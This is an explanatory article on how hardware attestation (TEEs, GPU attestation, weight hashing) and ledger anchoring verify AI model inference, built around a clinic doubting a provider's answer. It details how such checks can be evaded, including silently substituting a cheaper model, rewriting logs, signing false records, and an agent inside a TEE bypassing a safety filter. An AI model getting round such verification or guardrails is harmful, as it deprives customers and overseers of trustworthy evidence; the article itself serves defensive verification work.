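# Hardware attestation of AI computations and how it differs from anchoring records on a ledger

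## What "verifiable compute" means, and the two questions it covers

"Verifiable compute" refers to techniques that let one party check a computation run on another party's machine. Some systems give evidence of what the machine computed, usually through a processor that signs a statement of which program it has loaded. Others give evidence that a record of the computation hasn't changed since a certain date, usually by placing a fingerprint of the record on a ledger. Vendors use the term for both, and some products combine them.

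Suppose a clinic pays a provider for answers from a particular AI model, M. The clinic sends question x and receives answer y. Six months later, the clinic doubts that M produced the answer, and the provider responds with a log entry that lists M, x and y. The dispute raises two questions. What did the provider's machine compute? Has anyone changed the record since?

EigenCloud, which sells cloud services to AI developers, lists three things that can go wrong with the computation without the customer noticing. The provider may alter the prompt, alter the response, or run a different model from the one the customer pays for, such as a compressed version that is cheaper to run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between AI and blockchains, expresses what the customer wants to know as the equation Output = Program(Input). For the clinic,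 that is y = M(x). (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so strictly the input has to include those random choices too.) The equation doesn't cover what happened to the log entry afterwards. The provider has held that entry for six months and could have rewritten it at any time.

Ordinary business documents don't settle either question. Morrison, who had spent 17 years in the US federal government, recalled in her talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that the health companies she regulated submitted their test reports as PDFs, many of which contained screenshots.

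### Hashes, signatures, certificates, TEEs and ledgers

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Anyone who runs the same public hash function on the same text gets the same result, changing a single character changes the result, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. If the clinic keeps only the hash of y, it can check in six months whether a document presented as y matches the original, but it cannot recover y from the hash.

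A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If someone alters the message afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. It is not evidence that the message is true or that the holder obtained the key honestly.

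The clinic also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. If the clinic does not know who signed the certificate, it needs another certificate for the signer's key, and so on until it reaches a root key it already trusts. Together these certificates form a certificate chain. For a processor, the root key normally belongs to the chip maker. A checker verifies every signature in the chain and checks whether any issuer has revoked a certificate, as issuers do when a key leaks.

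Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a check in use. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on protected hardware, published a standard under which a model's weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves what it is running. A key broker checks the certificate chains, the signatures, the revocation status and the freshness of the evidence, meaning that it answers a new, single-use challenge and is not a copy of something older. The broker releases the decryption key only if these checks pass. The article notes that the method is limited because a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

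A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. As long as the isolation holds, a provider that runs a program in a TEE on its own computer cannot see or alter what the program does.

A ledger is a list of records that its keeper only adds to. The best-known kind is the blockchain, which Allen and colleagues compare to a bulletin board. It is a public, append-only log kept by many computers, which follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the entries. Every reader sees the same finalised log, and a valid entry is eventually added even if some computers try to block it.

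A ledger can be a blockchain or a log run by a single operator. *Aegon* (2026), a design for licensing content to AI systems, uses a single-operator log and arranges the hashes of its entries so that outsiders can check it. The paper argues that this makes the log as verifiable as a blockchain and as fast as an ordinary database. It also treats the operator as a trusted third party, and acknowledges that an attacker who took over the operator would put the ledger's integrity at risk. A blockchain spreads the trust over many operators but costs more to run.

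### Where the label comes from

The oldest use of "verifiable compute" comes from theoretical computer science. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, who imagined a single reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers with untested hardware and unreliable software. The idea remained theoretical for decades because the early proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check.

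*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009), presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2010, defined the problem in the form that gave the field its name. A client with a weak computer gives a worker a function F and some inputs. For each input x, the worker returns the result y = F(x) and "a proof that the computation of F was carried out correctly". Checking the proof must take substantially less work than computing F(x) from scratch. In the paper's protocol, the time to check grows only with the length of the output. The client must first do a one-time preparation, which takes more work as the size of the smallest circuit that computes F grows, so the method saves work when the client reuses the same F many times. This definition answers the question of what the worker computed. If F is the clinic's model M, the proof shows that y = M(x) without anyone having to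 trust the provider's software or chips. The definition does not cover how long anyone keeps the proof or the log entry beside it.

Walfish and Blumberg called their subject "proof-based verifiable computation" because customers had other ways to check a remote machine. They could have several machines repeat the work, which fails if the machines share a fault. They could audit a sample of the results, which catches a provider that cheats often but will probably miss one that cheated the clinic once. Or they could rely on trusted hardware and attestation, which requires a chain of trust and assumes that the hardware works.

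Companies later applied the name to that same hardware. EigenCloud's *Why does verifiable compute matter?* promises TEEs that produce "cryptographic proof of exactly what code executed and what it output". This also answers the question of what the machine computed, but "proof" now means something different. For Gennaro and colleagues, a proof is a mathematical object that a cheating worker cannot feasibly forge, whatever machine it uses. In the EigenCloud product, it is a signature, which is only as trustworthy as the chip that protects the signing key. The same page advertises trust "built on math, not promises", which is only partly true. Mathematics shows which key signed, but the customer relies on the manufacturer's word that the key is in a genuine, uncompromised processor.

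The blockchain sector uses the term most widely but has not agreed on which techniques it covers. Archetype's *Verifiable Compute* (2024), an essay from a crypto investment firm, reserves the term for cryptographic techniques and states that TEEs "do not provide verifiable compute". Inco's *What Is Verifiable Compute?* names TEEs as one of the two core approaches, along with zero-knowledge proofs (mathematical proofs that can also keep the data private). Automata Network's *Verifiable Compute*, a glossary entry, adds multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without showing one another their data.

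A single vendor may also use "verifiable" for several mechanisms. When EigenCloud launched its AI services in 2025, it applied the word to a TEE service and to a second service that lets anyone with a suitable graphics chip rerun the same prompt through the same model and compare the answers. It also planned to add zero-knowledge proofs and financial penalties for operators who misbehave. SiliconANGLE's *EigenCloud launches platform for ‘verifiable’ AI infrastructure* (2025) described all of this as a verifiable computing layer "using blockchain technology". The TEE, the repeated run and the mathematical proof each provide evidence about what the machine computed. Penalties discourage misbehavior, but applying them requires one of the other mechanisms to show that an operator misbehaved.

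The name also covers records on a ledger. Hedera (2024) announced that the startup EQTY Lab would anchor a product called Verifiable Compute on the Hedera network, and promised "a tamper-proof history of all AI operations", with a timestamp for each. Taken by itself, that phrase is about whether anyone has changed the record. *Verified Confidential Computing* (Kimmich, 2025), a post on an industry consortium's blog, groups hardware and records under one term, describing "verified compute frameworks" as systems that build on TEEs and add immutable logs of inputs, outputs and the state of the environment.

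People who work with blockchains treat the two questions as one because, on a blockchain that executes programs, every validator (a computer that helps maintain the chain) repeats every computation before accepting the result. A finalised entry is therefore both a checked result and a fixed record. Allen and colleagues list blockchains beside TEEs and mathematical proofs as "trusted computers". But repeating every computation takes a lot of computing power, and they note that heavy computation has to happen elsewhere. A large language model needs heavy computation. If the provider runs M on its own servers and sends the chain a line of text about it, the validators agree that the line arrived and in what order. None of them has run M, so the chain holds a permanent record of a computation they haven't checked.

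Standards writers have since begun to treat the two jobs as separate parts of one design. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes a specification for records of what AI agents do. The specification uses one set of internet standards for hardware attestation and a separate draft for anchoring records in a transparency ledger.

### Attestation and anchoring defined

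RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines attestation broadly, as "technical assurances about relevant properties of a system", and its examples include a model's fairness and performance. Under that definition, a compliance form from the provider could count. In hardware security, the word has a much narrower meaning. It refers to a signed statement, produced by hardware or firmware, of which code and configuration a TEE has loaded. The provider does not write this statement, and it does not cover whether M gives good medical advice.

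An attestation that only identifies the loaded code also doesn't include x or y. Morrison made the related point that conventional TEE attestations prove the environment and its confidentiality, and that proof of the computation is an addition to this. To link the code to a particular answer, the program inside the TEE has to put hashes of the question and the answer in the document that the hardware signs.

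Anchoring means placing the hash of a record with an outside timestamping service, public log or blockchain, so that later changes to the record can be detected. The outside party receives only the hash, so a patient's details can stay between the clinic and the provider. To check a log entry six months later, the clinic hashes the entry the provider produces and compares the result with the anchored value. If they match, the entry existed in this form when the provider anchored it. The outside party has not seen the model run and usually has not seen the entry.

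### How one can hold while the other fails

Suppose the provider runs M on x in a TEE and returns y. The clinic's software checks the attestation that day, finds it valid and discards it. Four months later the provider notices that y was dangerous advice and rewrites the log to make the answer look harmless. The attestation was genuine and y did come from M, but the log no longer shows y. The provider could also run M on x again, get a milder answer with an equally genuine attestation, and present that run as the original, unless something in the evidence establishes when the run took place. If the provider had anchored the hash of the log entry on the first day, and the clinic had recorded where, the edited entry would no longer match the hash. The mismatch would reveal the edit but not the original wording.

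Now suppose the provider runs a cheaper model on x, gets y, writes a log entry that attributes y to M, signs the entry and anchors its hash a second later. Six months later, the signature is valid, the hash matches and the date is right. Nobody has altered the record, but it was false when the provider wrote it. It lacks capture authenticity, the property that a record was true to the event when it was first written. Allen and colleagues include this case in their list of common misconceptions about AI and blockchains. A transaction stating that model X received input Y and gave result Z does not prove that X ran. Proving that requires a TEE or computationally intensive cryptography.

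Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, finds the same weakness in the signed, tamper-evident records that AI agents keep of their own actions. If the operator has secretly swapped the model, the software still produces well-formed, correctly signed records, because the system under suspicion is the one writing them. He compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. He wants both, since the logbook contains information that the recorder does not, such as who authorised an action and why. The comparison slightly overstates the hardware's independence. An independent investigator opens the flight recorder after a crash, whereas the clinic's evidence comes from a processor in the provider's own building. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor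 and whoever checks the evidence, rather than removing the need for it.

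## How a protected processor proves which code it is running

*RFC 9334*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual names for the parties to an attestation. The provider's machine is the Attester and produces Evidence about itself. The chip maker is the Endorser and vouches for the hardware. A Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements that approved code should have. The Verifier checks the Evidence against these values, under rules that a Verifier Owner sets, and issues an Attestation Result. The Relying Party, here the clinic, decides what to do with that result, under rules that a Relying Party Owner sets.

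One organisation can hold several roles. The clinic might run its own verifier. The provider might supply the reference values for its own software. This saves work, but the clinic is then checking the provider's machine against the provider's own description of it.

The result can reach the clinic by two routes. In the "passport" model, the provider's machine sends its Evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that to the clinic. In the "background-check" model, the machine sends the Evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to the verifier. If a dispute arises and the clinic has only a signed result, it has to trust the verifier's past judgement, because it has no Evidence that someone else could check again.

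### From the chip's key to the signed report

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes the attestation process for AMD's SEV-SNP technology, which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change everything inside the virtual machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

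AMD burns secret values into each processor at the factory. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, derives the attestation key from these secrets and the version numbers of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware). Each chip has its own key, which changes when its firmware changes. An attacker who learns the key for one firmware version cannot compute the key for another, so a verifier can refuse versions with known flaws. This protection depends on the burned-in values staying secret, and researchers have extracted them from one generation of AMD chips. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's attestation key.

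The Secure Processor measures the virtual machine while the hypervisor loads it, one page (a small block of memory) at a time. For each page it computes a new value from the previous one:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

H is the hash function SHA-384, and the measurement is the value after the last page. Each value feeds into the next, so altering one byte, moving a page or loading two pages in a different order changes the measurement.

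In a typical set-up, the measured pages hold the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small initial file system, the start-up options and the processor's starting state. The measurement leaves out whatever the machine loads later, such as disks and downloaded code. Some set-ups measure less. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential computing in public clouds, notes that the launch measurement typically includes only the firmware. Developers have worked around this by writing the hashes of the kernel, initial file system and start-up options into a table inside the firmware image. The chip measures this table along with the firmware, and the firmware checks each component against it as the machine starts.

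To cover an application as well, each layer has to measure the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent code in the chip measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. Intel's TDX, its equivalent of SEV-SNP, has registers for these measurements. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), one register holds the measurement of the firmware at launch. Software fills the others as the machine starts, with separate registers for the firmware's configuration, the kernel and its start-up options, and applications. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a slightly different division, in which the start-up options have their own register, so the verifier needs to know which convention the firmware follows. If any layer starts the next without measuring it, the report identifies the code only up to that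 point.

The provider might run the approved program once, save the report and then switch to another program. To guard against this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number used only once, and the program inside the TEE puts it in the report data. If the signed report contains the same number, the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number.

Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting date "rough" because a nonce shows when the chip signed the information, not when the chip collected it. An SEV-SNP machine that started three weeks ago will answer today's nonce with a three-week-old measurement. A signed timestamp would be more direct, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the host, which they are designed not to rely on. A nonce is also evidence of the signing date only for the party that chose it. If the clinic shows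 the exchange to an auditor six months later, the auditor must take the clinic's word for when it picked the number.

The program sends its request, with the report data, to the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read or alter. The Secure Processor then signs a report of about one kilobyte that contains the measurement, the report data, the chip's identity, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on. The report data field holds only 64 bytes, so programs that need to commit to more usually put a hash of a longer document there. The field can also hold a hash of the public key for a network connection, which ties the connection to the TEE.

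### Checking the report and releasing the key

The verifier reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report, downloads the matching certificates from AMD, and checks that they chain up to AMD's root key. Then it checks the signature on the report. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one.

At this point the verifier has confirmed only that the report comes from genuine AMD hardware. It still has to compare the measurement with the reference value, match the nonce, reject outdated firmware and check that debugging is off. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the procedure to checking the signature, measurement and nonce. A verifier that made only those three checks would accept a genuine chip whose firmware has a known vulnerability.

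By the time the verifier discovers a wrong measurement, the wrong program has already run. On SEV-SNP, the owner of the software can prevent this by signing the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor then will not start a virtual machine whose measurement doesn't match.

As another safeguard, the owner of model M can encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and have a key management service withhold the decryption key until the program proves what code it is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the exchange. The program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation document. The key management service verifies the document, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the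 program in the TEE has the matching private key, so the host that carries the message cannot decrypt it.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that divides the same job among more parties. The key broker sends the evidence to a separate attestation service, which compares it with measurements from a reference value provider. If the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a token it can use to request the key.

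With key release, a machine that fails the check does not get the decryption key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from an industry standards body, points out that a verifier adds no security if it only logs attestations that nobody reads. But key release mainly protects the owner of M, and its security depends on the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about services that run in the model owner's cloud account, where an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE.

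### Whom the customer trusts in SEV-SNP, TDX and Nitro

TDX also protects a whole virtual machine and encrypts its memory, but it signs reports differently. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that a component called the TDX module writes a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A separate protected program on that machine, the Quoting Enclave, checks the authentication code and signs the report, which is then called a "quote". The certificates for this signature lead back to Intel. The Quoting Enclave runs in SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates single programs, so TDX customers rely on SGX as well.

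Both designs replace trust in the operator's software with trust in a chip maker. However, Asad and colleagues state that SEV-SNP relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. In current clouds, that is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor. If the clinic's provider owns the servers, the clinic must therefore trust the provider it suspects not to tamper with the hardware.

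The attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component on the server, so that the infrastructure provider also vouches for the machine.

Amazon's version, AWS Nitro Enclaves, requires users to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware, runs the hypervisor and signs the attestation document. The hypervisor keeps the enclave separate from the customer's other software without relying on memory encryption with a key that the hypervisor lacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon designed the Nitro system to shut out its own operators entirely and includes this guarantee in its service terms. Such controls are hard for outsiders to verify, and Amazon's evidence includes a third-party review.

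If the provider rents Nitro machines from Amazon, the enclave prevents the provider from accessing the running program, and Amazon acts as a third party between the provider and the clinic. If Amazon were the provider, the evidence would come from a party to the dispute.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signs the report | A separate processor on the chip | A protected program on the same machine | Amazon's Nitro system |
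| What keeps the operator out | Memory encryption and integrity checks in the chip | Memory encryption and integrity checks in the chip | Amazon's hypervisor, hardware and access rules |
| Whom the customer trusts | AMD, and whoever houses the machine | Intel, and whoever houses the machine | Amazon |

In public clouds, the difference between the columns is smaller than it appears in the table. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, and that some intervene in the attestation process. This also applies to services built on AMD and Intel chips. It matters particularly in health care, where the German certification body gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records, among other uses, and wants technical barriers to keep the infrastructure provider from accessing the cryptographic keys.

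### Why the GPU has to be inside the boundary

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor (CPU). If only the CPU is protected, the program has to send the clinic's question and the model's weights out of the TEE to a device that the host controls. The host could then read them or alter the answer without changing the CPU's attestation report.

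Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this. One is to give the protected part of the CPU exclusive access to an ordinary GPU. They consider this not fully secure, because the data crosses to the GPU unencrypted. The other is to use a GPU that has its own protection, such as NVIDIA's H100 and its successors. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other, and the GPU blocks the host from accessing its protected memory.

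The GPU has its own attestation, which Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the key. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier inside the protected virtual machine collects the certificates, some from the GPU and some from NVIDIA's driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

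The verifier then requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares those records with signed lists of expected values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The records describe firmware and configuration. They can show that the clinic's question went to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the expected state, but they do not identify the model.

The link between the two processors is not fully protected. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's commands to the GPU and found that the contents were encrypted but much of the accompanying information was not. A malicious host could change some of this unencrypted information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not fully assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because parts of NVIDIA's software for it are closed source.

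Intel (2026) states that a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own, because it relies on a protected virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and manage its data. A verifier therefore needs to check evidence from the CPU and the GPU together, which is called composite attestation. In Intel's service, the customer's software collects a TDX quote and evidence from up to eight GPUs and sends them in one request. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed result that Intel includes in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets no result. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

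A verifier with valid reports from a CPU and a GPU still needs evidence that this CPU was using this GPU. The software in the virtual machine connects the two by checking the GPU and setting up an encrypted channel to it. If the CPU's measurement covers that software, the verifier has grounds to believe that the software performed both steps. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of machines, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in the combined report. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts of a device and passes it on.

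In this arrangement, NVIDIA endorses the hardware, supplies the reference values and runs the service that compares them. The clinic can use the Evidence to detect interference with a GPU after NVIDIA made it, but it has to trust NVIDIA about the quality of NVIDIA's own work.

### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA reported in 2026 that models on its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal performance in confidential mode. Its detailed results show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

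Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They measured performance losses of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and up to 39% on a single GPU with unmodified software. Both work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software but not chips, and so has an interest in the technology doing well.

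Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Anonym, part of Mozilla, have less of a stake in the results. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they tested an older H100 rented from Google Cloud. They reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divided the difference by the lower throughput, measured in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are about 15% and 17.5%. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22% and 28%.

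| Measured by | Set-up (all under Intel TDX) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chip maker's own figures) | HGX B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang serving software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), modified SGLang | about 3% on eight GPUs, 1.5% on four |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | about 15% |
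| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | about 17.5% |

The newer chips have not necessarily solved the problem. Asad and Grunseid got very different results from the same chip by changing the software. Wang and colleagues did not trace where their losses arose, so software may have held back the H100 as well.

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown they measured to encrypted communication, since the GPU calculates at practically normal speed. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. A model adds one token (a word or part of a word) to each answer per step, so the delay per step is roughly the number of commands in that step times 12 microseconds. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, about 185 commands added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording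 the commands in advance and sending them as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With a modification that stops the copying from holding up the GPU, a different model on a single B200 ran at close to normal speed.

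Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a further slowdown that software can't remove. The links carry roughly 10 to 18% less data, which matters most while the GPUs are jointly processing the prompt. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14% for 256-token answers but about 1% for 2,048-token answers, so a clinic that wants short answers would be among the more expensive customers to serve. Training, where GPUs exchange data constantly, took 10 to 13% longer in most tests and 24% longer in one that used lower-precision numbers. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller model on an H200, where the slowdown shrank as inputs and batches of requests grew.

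The benchmark by Asad and Grunseid excludes the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to individual requests. This timing also means the evidence normally exists before the clinic sends its question.

### Where the reference values come from

If the report passes every check and the measurement equals the reference value, the clinic knows that the machine started with code that has this hash. If the provider supplied only the hash, the code could be a program that sends x to a cheaper model and labels the answer as M's. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show how it behaves, so the chip measures a program with a backdoor as accurately as any other. The Trusted Computing Group likewise argues that a software hash is meaningful only when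 tied to something like an audit or published code.

Someone the clinic trusts therefore has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making it available to everyone with something at stake, because the program handles both the customer's data and the model owner's weights. But reading the source code is not enough, because whoever turns it into a runnable program can add code that isn't in the source, and so can an attacker who has broken into the computer used for this step.

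The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same file. An auditor can then build the program independently and compute the measurement that the chip should report. For SEV-SNP, a public tool computes it from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, start-up options and number of virtual processors. Every byte has to match, so a different timestamp inside a file or a newer version of a software library is enough to change the hash. For Nitro Enclaves, compiling the program, packaging it as a container and converting the container into Amazon's format all have to be reproducible.

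Without a reproducible build, an auditor can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or the parties can agree on a program that a third party has built and checked. Few clinics will do any of this themselves. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that software makers undergo a single audit that all customers can rely on, or publish their programs for anyone to inspect, with a public log to stop the makers from quietly deploying a different version.

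An auditor has to take some reference values on trust. NVIDIA supplies the expected values for the GPU, and a cloud operator may supply firmware that the clinic cannot rebuild. Rebuilding the rest of the code still leaves the auditor with much less to take on trust, since that is where a provider could most easily hide a switch to another model.

An auditor who has rebuilt the program byte for byte may still not be able to tell which model it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend writing the program as a general-purpose loader that contains no weights and can run many models. The loader's measurement is the same whether it loads M or a cheaper substitute.

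## Tying one answer to one model and one input

An attestation made at start-up identifies the software a machine loaded. The clinic wants to know what that software did with question x, perhaps weeks after start-up. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out in *VECODI* (2026) that remote attestation certifies what a device has installed but "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes". A provider could run M in a TEE, keep a valid attestation report, and send the clinic an answer from a cheaper model on another machine.

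Proof of execution is the stronger claim that a particular program f ran to completion on input x and returned y. In the protocol that Kiri and colleagues describe, the verifier sends a random challenge, names the program and may supply an input. The device runs the program, and a trusted component aborts the run if anything interferes. If the program finishes, the trusted component signs a token that covers the challenge, the program's code, the point where execution entered that code, the input and the output. The entry point matters because an attacker who jumps into the middle of an approved program may skip its checks.

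Their system is for microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and similar devices, where most software runs outside the protected part of the chip. In a data centre, the whole program usually runs inside the TEE, whose isolation protects it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that route requests to language models, reduces this protection to two assumptions about the hardware. It assumes that, except with negligible probability, nobody can make a loaded program return anything other than what its code computes, and nobody can produce a valid report for a combination of program, input and output that no TEE produced.

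The paper's model assumes that the hardware itself records inputs and outputs. A real processor cannot distinguish the bytes of a question from those of an answer, so the program has to supply the inputs and outputs to be recorded.

### Putting the question and answer in the report

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the usual construction. A public program f receives x, computes y and then computes

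d = Hash(x, y)

The program writes d into the report data and requests an attestation report. The hardware signs d together with m, the measurement of f. The clinic checks the signature and the measurement as usual, and also hashes its own copies of x and y and compares the result with d. If the provider has changed one character of the answer, the hash won't match d.

The program can also take an input that the clinic never sees, such as the provider's private instructions. Jin and colleagues use this to show that a public safety filter ran on a private AI agent. The agent's language model ran on an outside company's service, so their reports tie an answer to the filter program but not to any weights.

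The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the report data, so the signature alone does not establish that f computed y from x. That inference also requires f's code to be public and always commit truthfully. Someone has to read the code and confirm that f can write d only after computing y from the x it received. The measurement then shows that this code was loaded, and the isolation keeps the provider from changing it during the run.

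The construction fails if f also contains a function that signs any pair of texts the operator submits. The provider can then get an answer from a cheap model, submit it to f along with x, and receive a genuine report with the right measurement. An accidental flaw can have the same effect. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE could bypass their filter, because the hardware never measured the agent. They suggest limiting whatever the program loads later to text that cannot execute.

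The hash also needs to depend on where x ends and y begins. If f simply joins x and y end to end, a question ending in "5" with the answer "0 mg" has the same hash as an otherwise identical question ending in "50" with the answer " mg". Phala, a company that runs attested AI services, avoids this by hashing the request and the response separately and signing the two hashes with a colon between them.

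The customer also has to keep the exact bytes of the request and response, which Phala's *Verify signature* tells customers to match against the hashes. When the answer is streamed, the hash covers the formatting of the stream as well as the words. A clinic that copied only the text of y into a patient's file could not reproduce the hash later.

### Identifying the weights

If the program f is a general-purpose loader, a report that links f, the input x and the output y does not identify which model f loaded. The weights are in effect another input, so the evidence has to cover them too.

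The simplest method is to put the weights inside the image that the hardware measures at launch, so the measurement covers them. Each model then needs its own image, and any change to the serving software or the weights produces a new reference value. Tinfoil (2026), which sells attested inference (inference means running a trained model to get answers), decided against this because most of the image is the same for every model.

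Tinfoil instead measures a fixed hash of the weights, together with code that rejects any data that doesn't match it. Its tool, Modelwrap, divides the disk image that holds the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes groups of those hashes, repeating until a single 32-byte root hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, so changing any block changes the root, and a computer can check one block against the root without reading the other blocks.

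Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel's start-up options. When the serving software reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and checks it against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the read fails. The launch measurement covers both these options and the code that enforces the root hash, so an attestation report identifies the weights even if it was made before the machine loaded any of them.

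Checking each read protects against a host that controls the disk. If the program verified a signature on the weights once and read them afterwards, the host could replace them in between. The checks mainly slow start-up. According to Tinfoil's own benchmarks, loading from a fast drive takes about 80% longer, and the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed.

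If M is a public model, the clinic or its auditor can download the same version, build the tree and compare the roots. If the weights are secret, the clinic can still detect a change of model by comparing the root in June with the root in January. But it can't tell whether the January model was M unless M's owner has published M's root.

A third approach, used in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), lets the machine load any weights but has measured code hash them and report the result. The program hashes the weights once, at start-up, which took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The verifier has to do more here than with Modelwrap, which prevents the machine from loading weights that don't match a fixed hash. A machine that only reports the hash can run a cheaper model and report that model's hash correctly, and the clinic's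 software will accept the substitute unless it compares the hash with M's.

None of these methods verifies how the software uses the weights. Serving software can convert the correct weights, as it loads them, to a less precise form that takes fewer resources to run, or it can drop part of a long question. The measured part therefore has to include the serving software and its settings.

### The clinic's question in a Trusted Model Environment

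Duddu and He designed their Trusted Model Environment to let several parties use a language model on their private data without revealing it to one another. Their prototype runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It produces a chain of attestations that would suit the clinic's dispute.

At start-up, code inside the TEE hashes M's weights and produces a model attestation:

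σ_M = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

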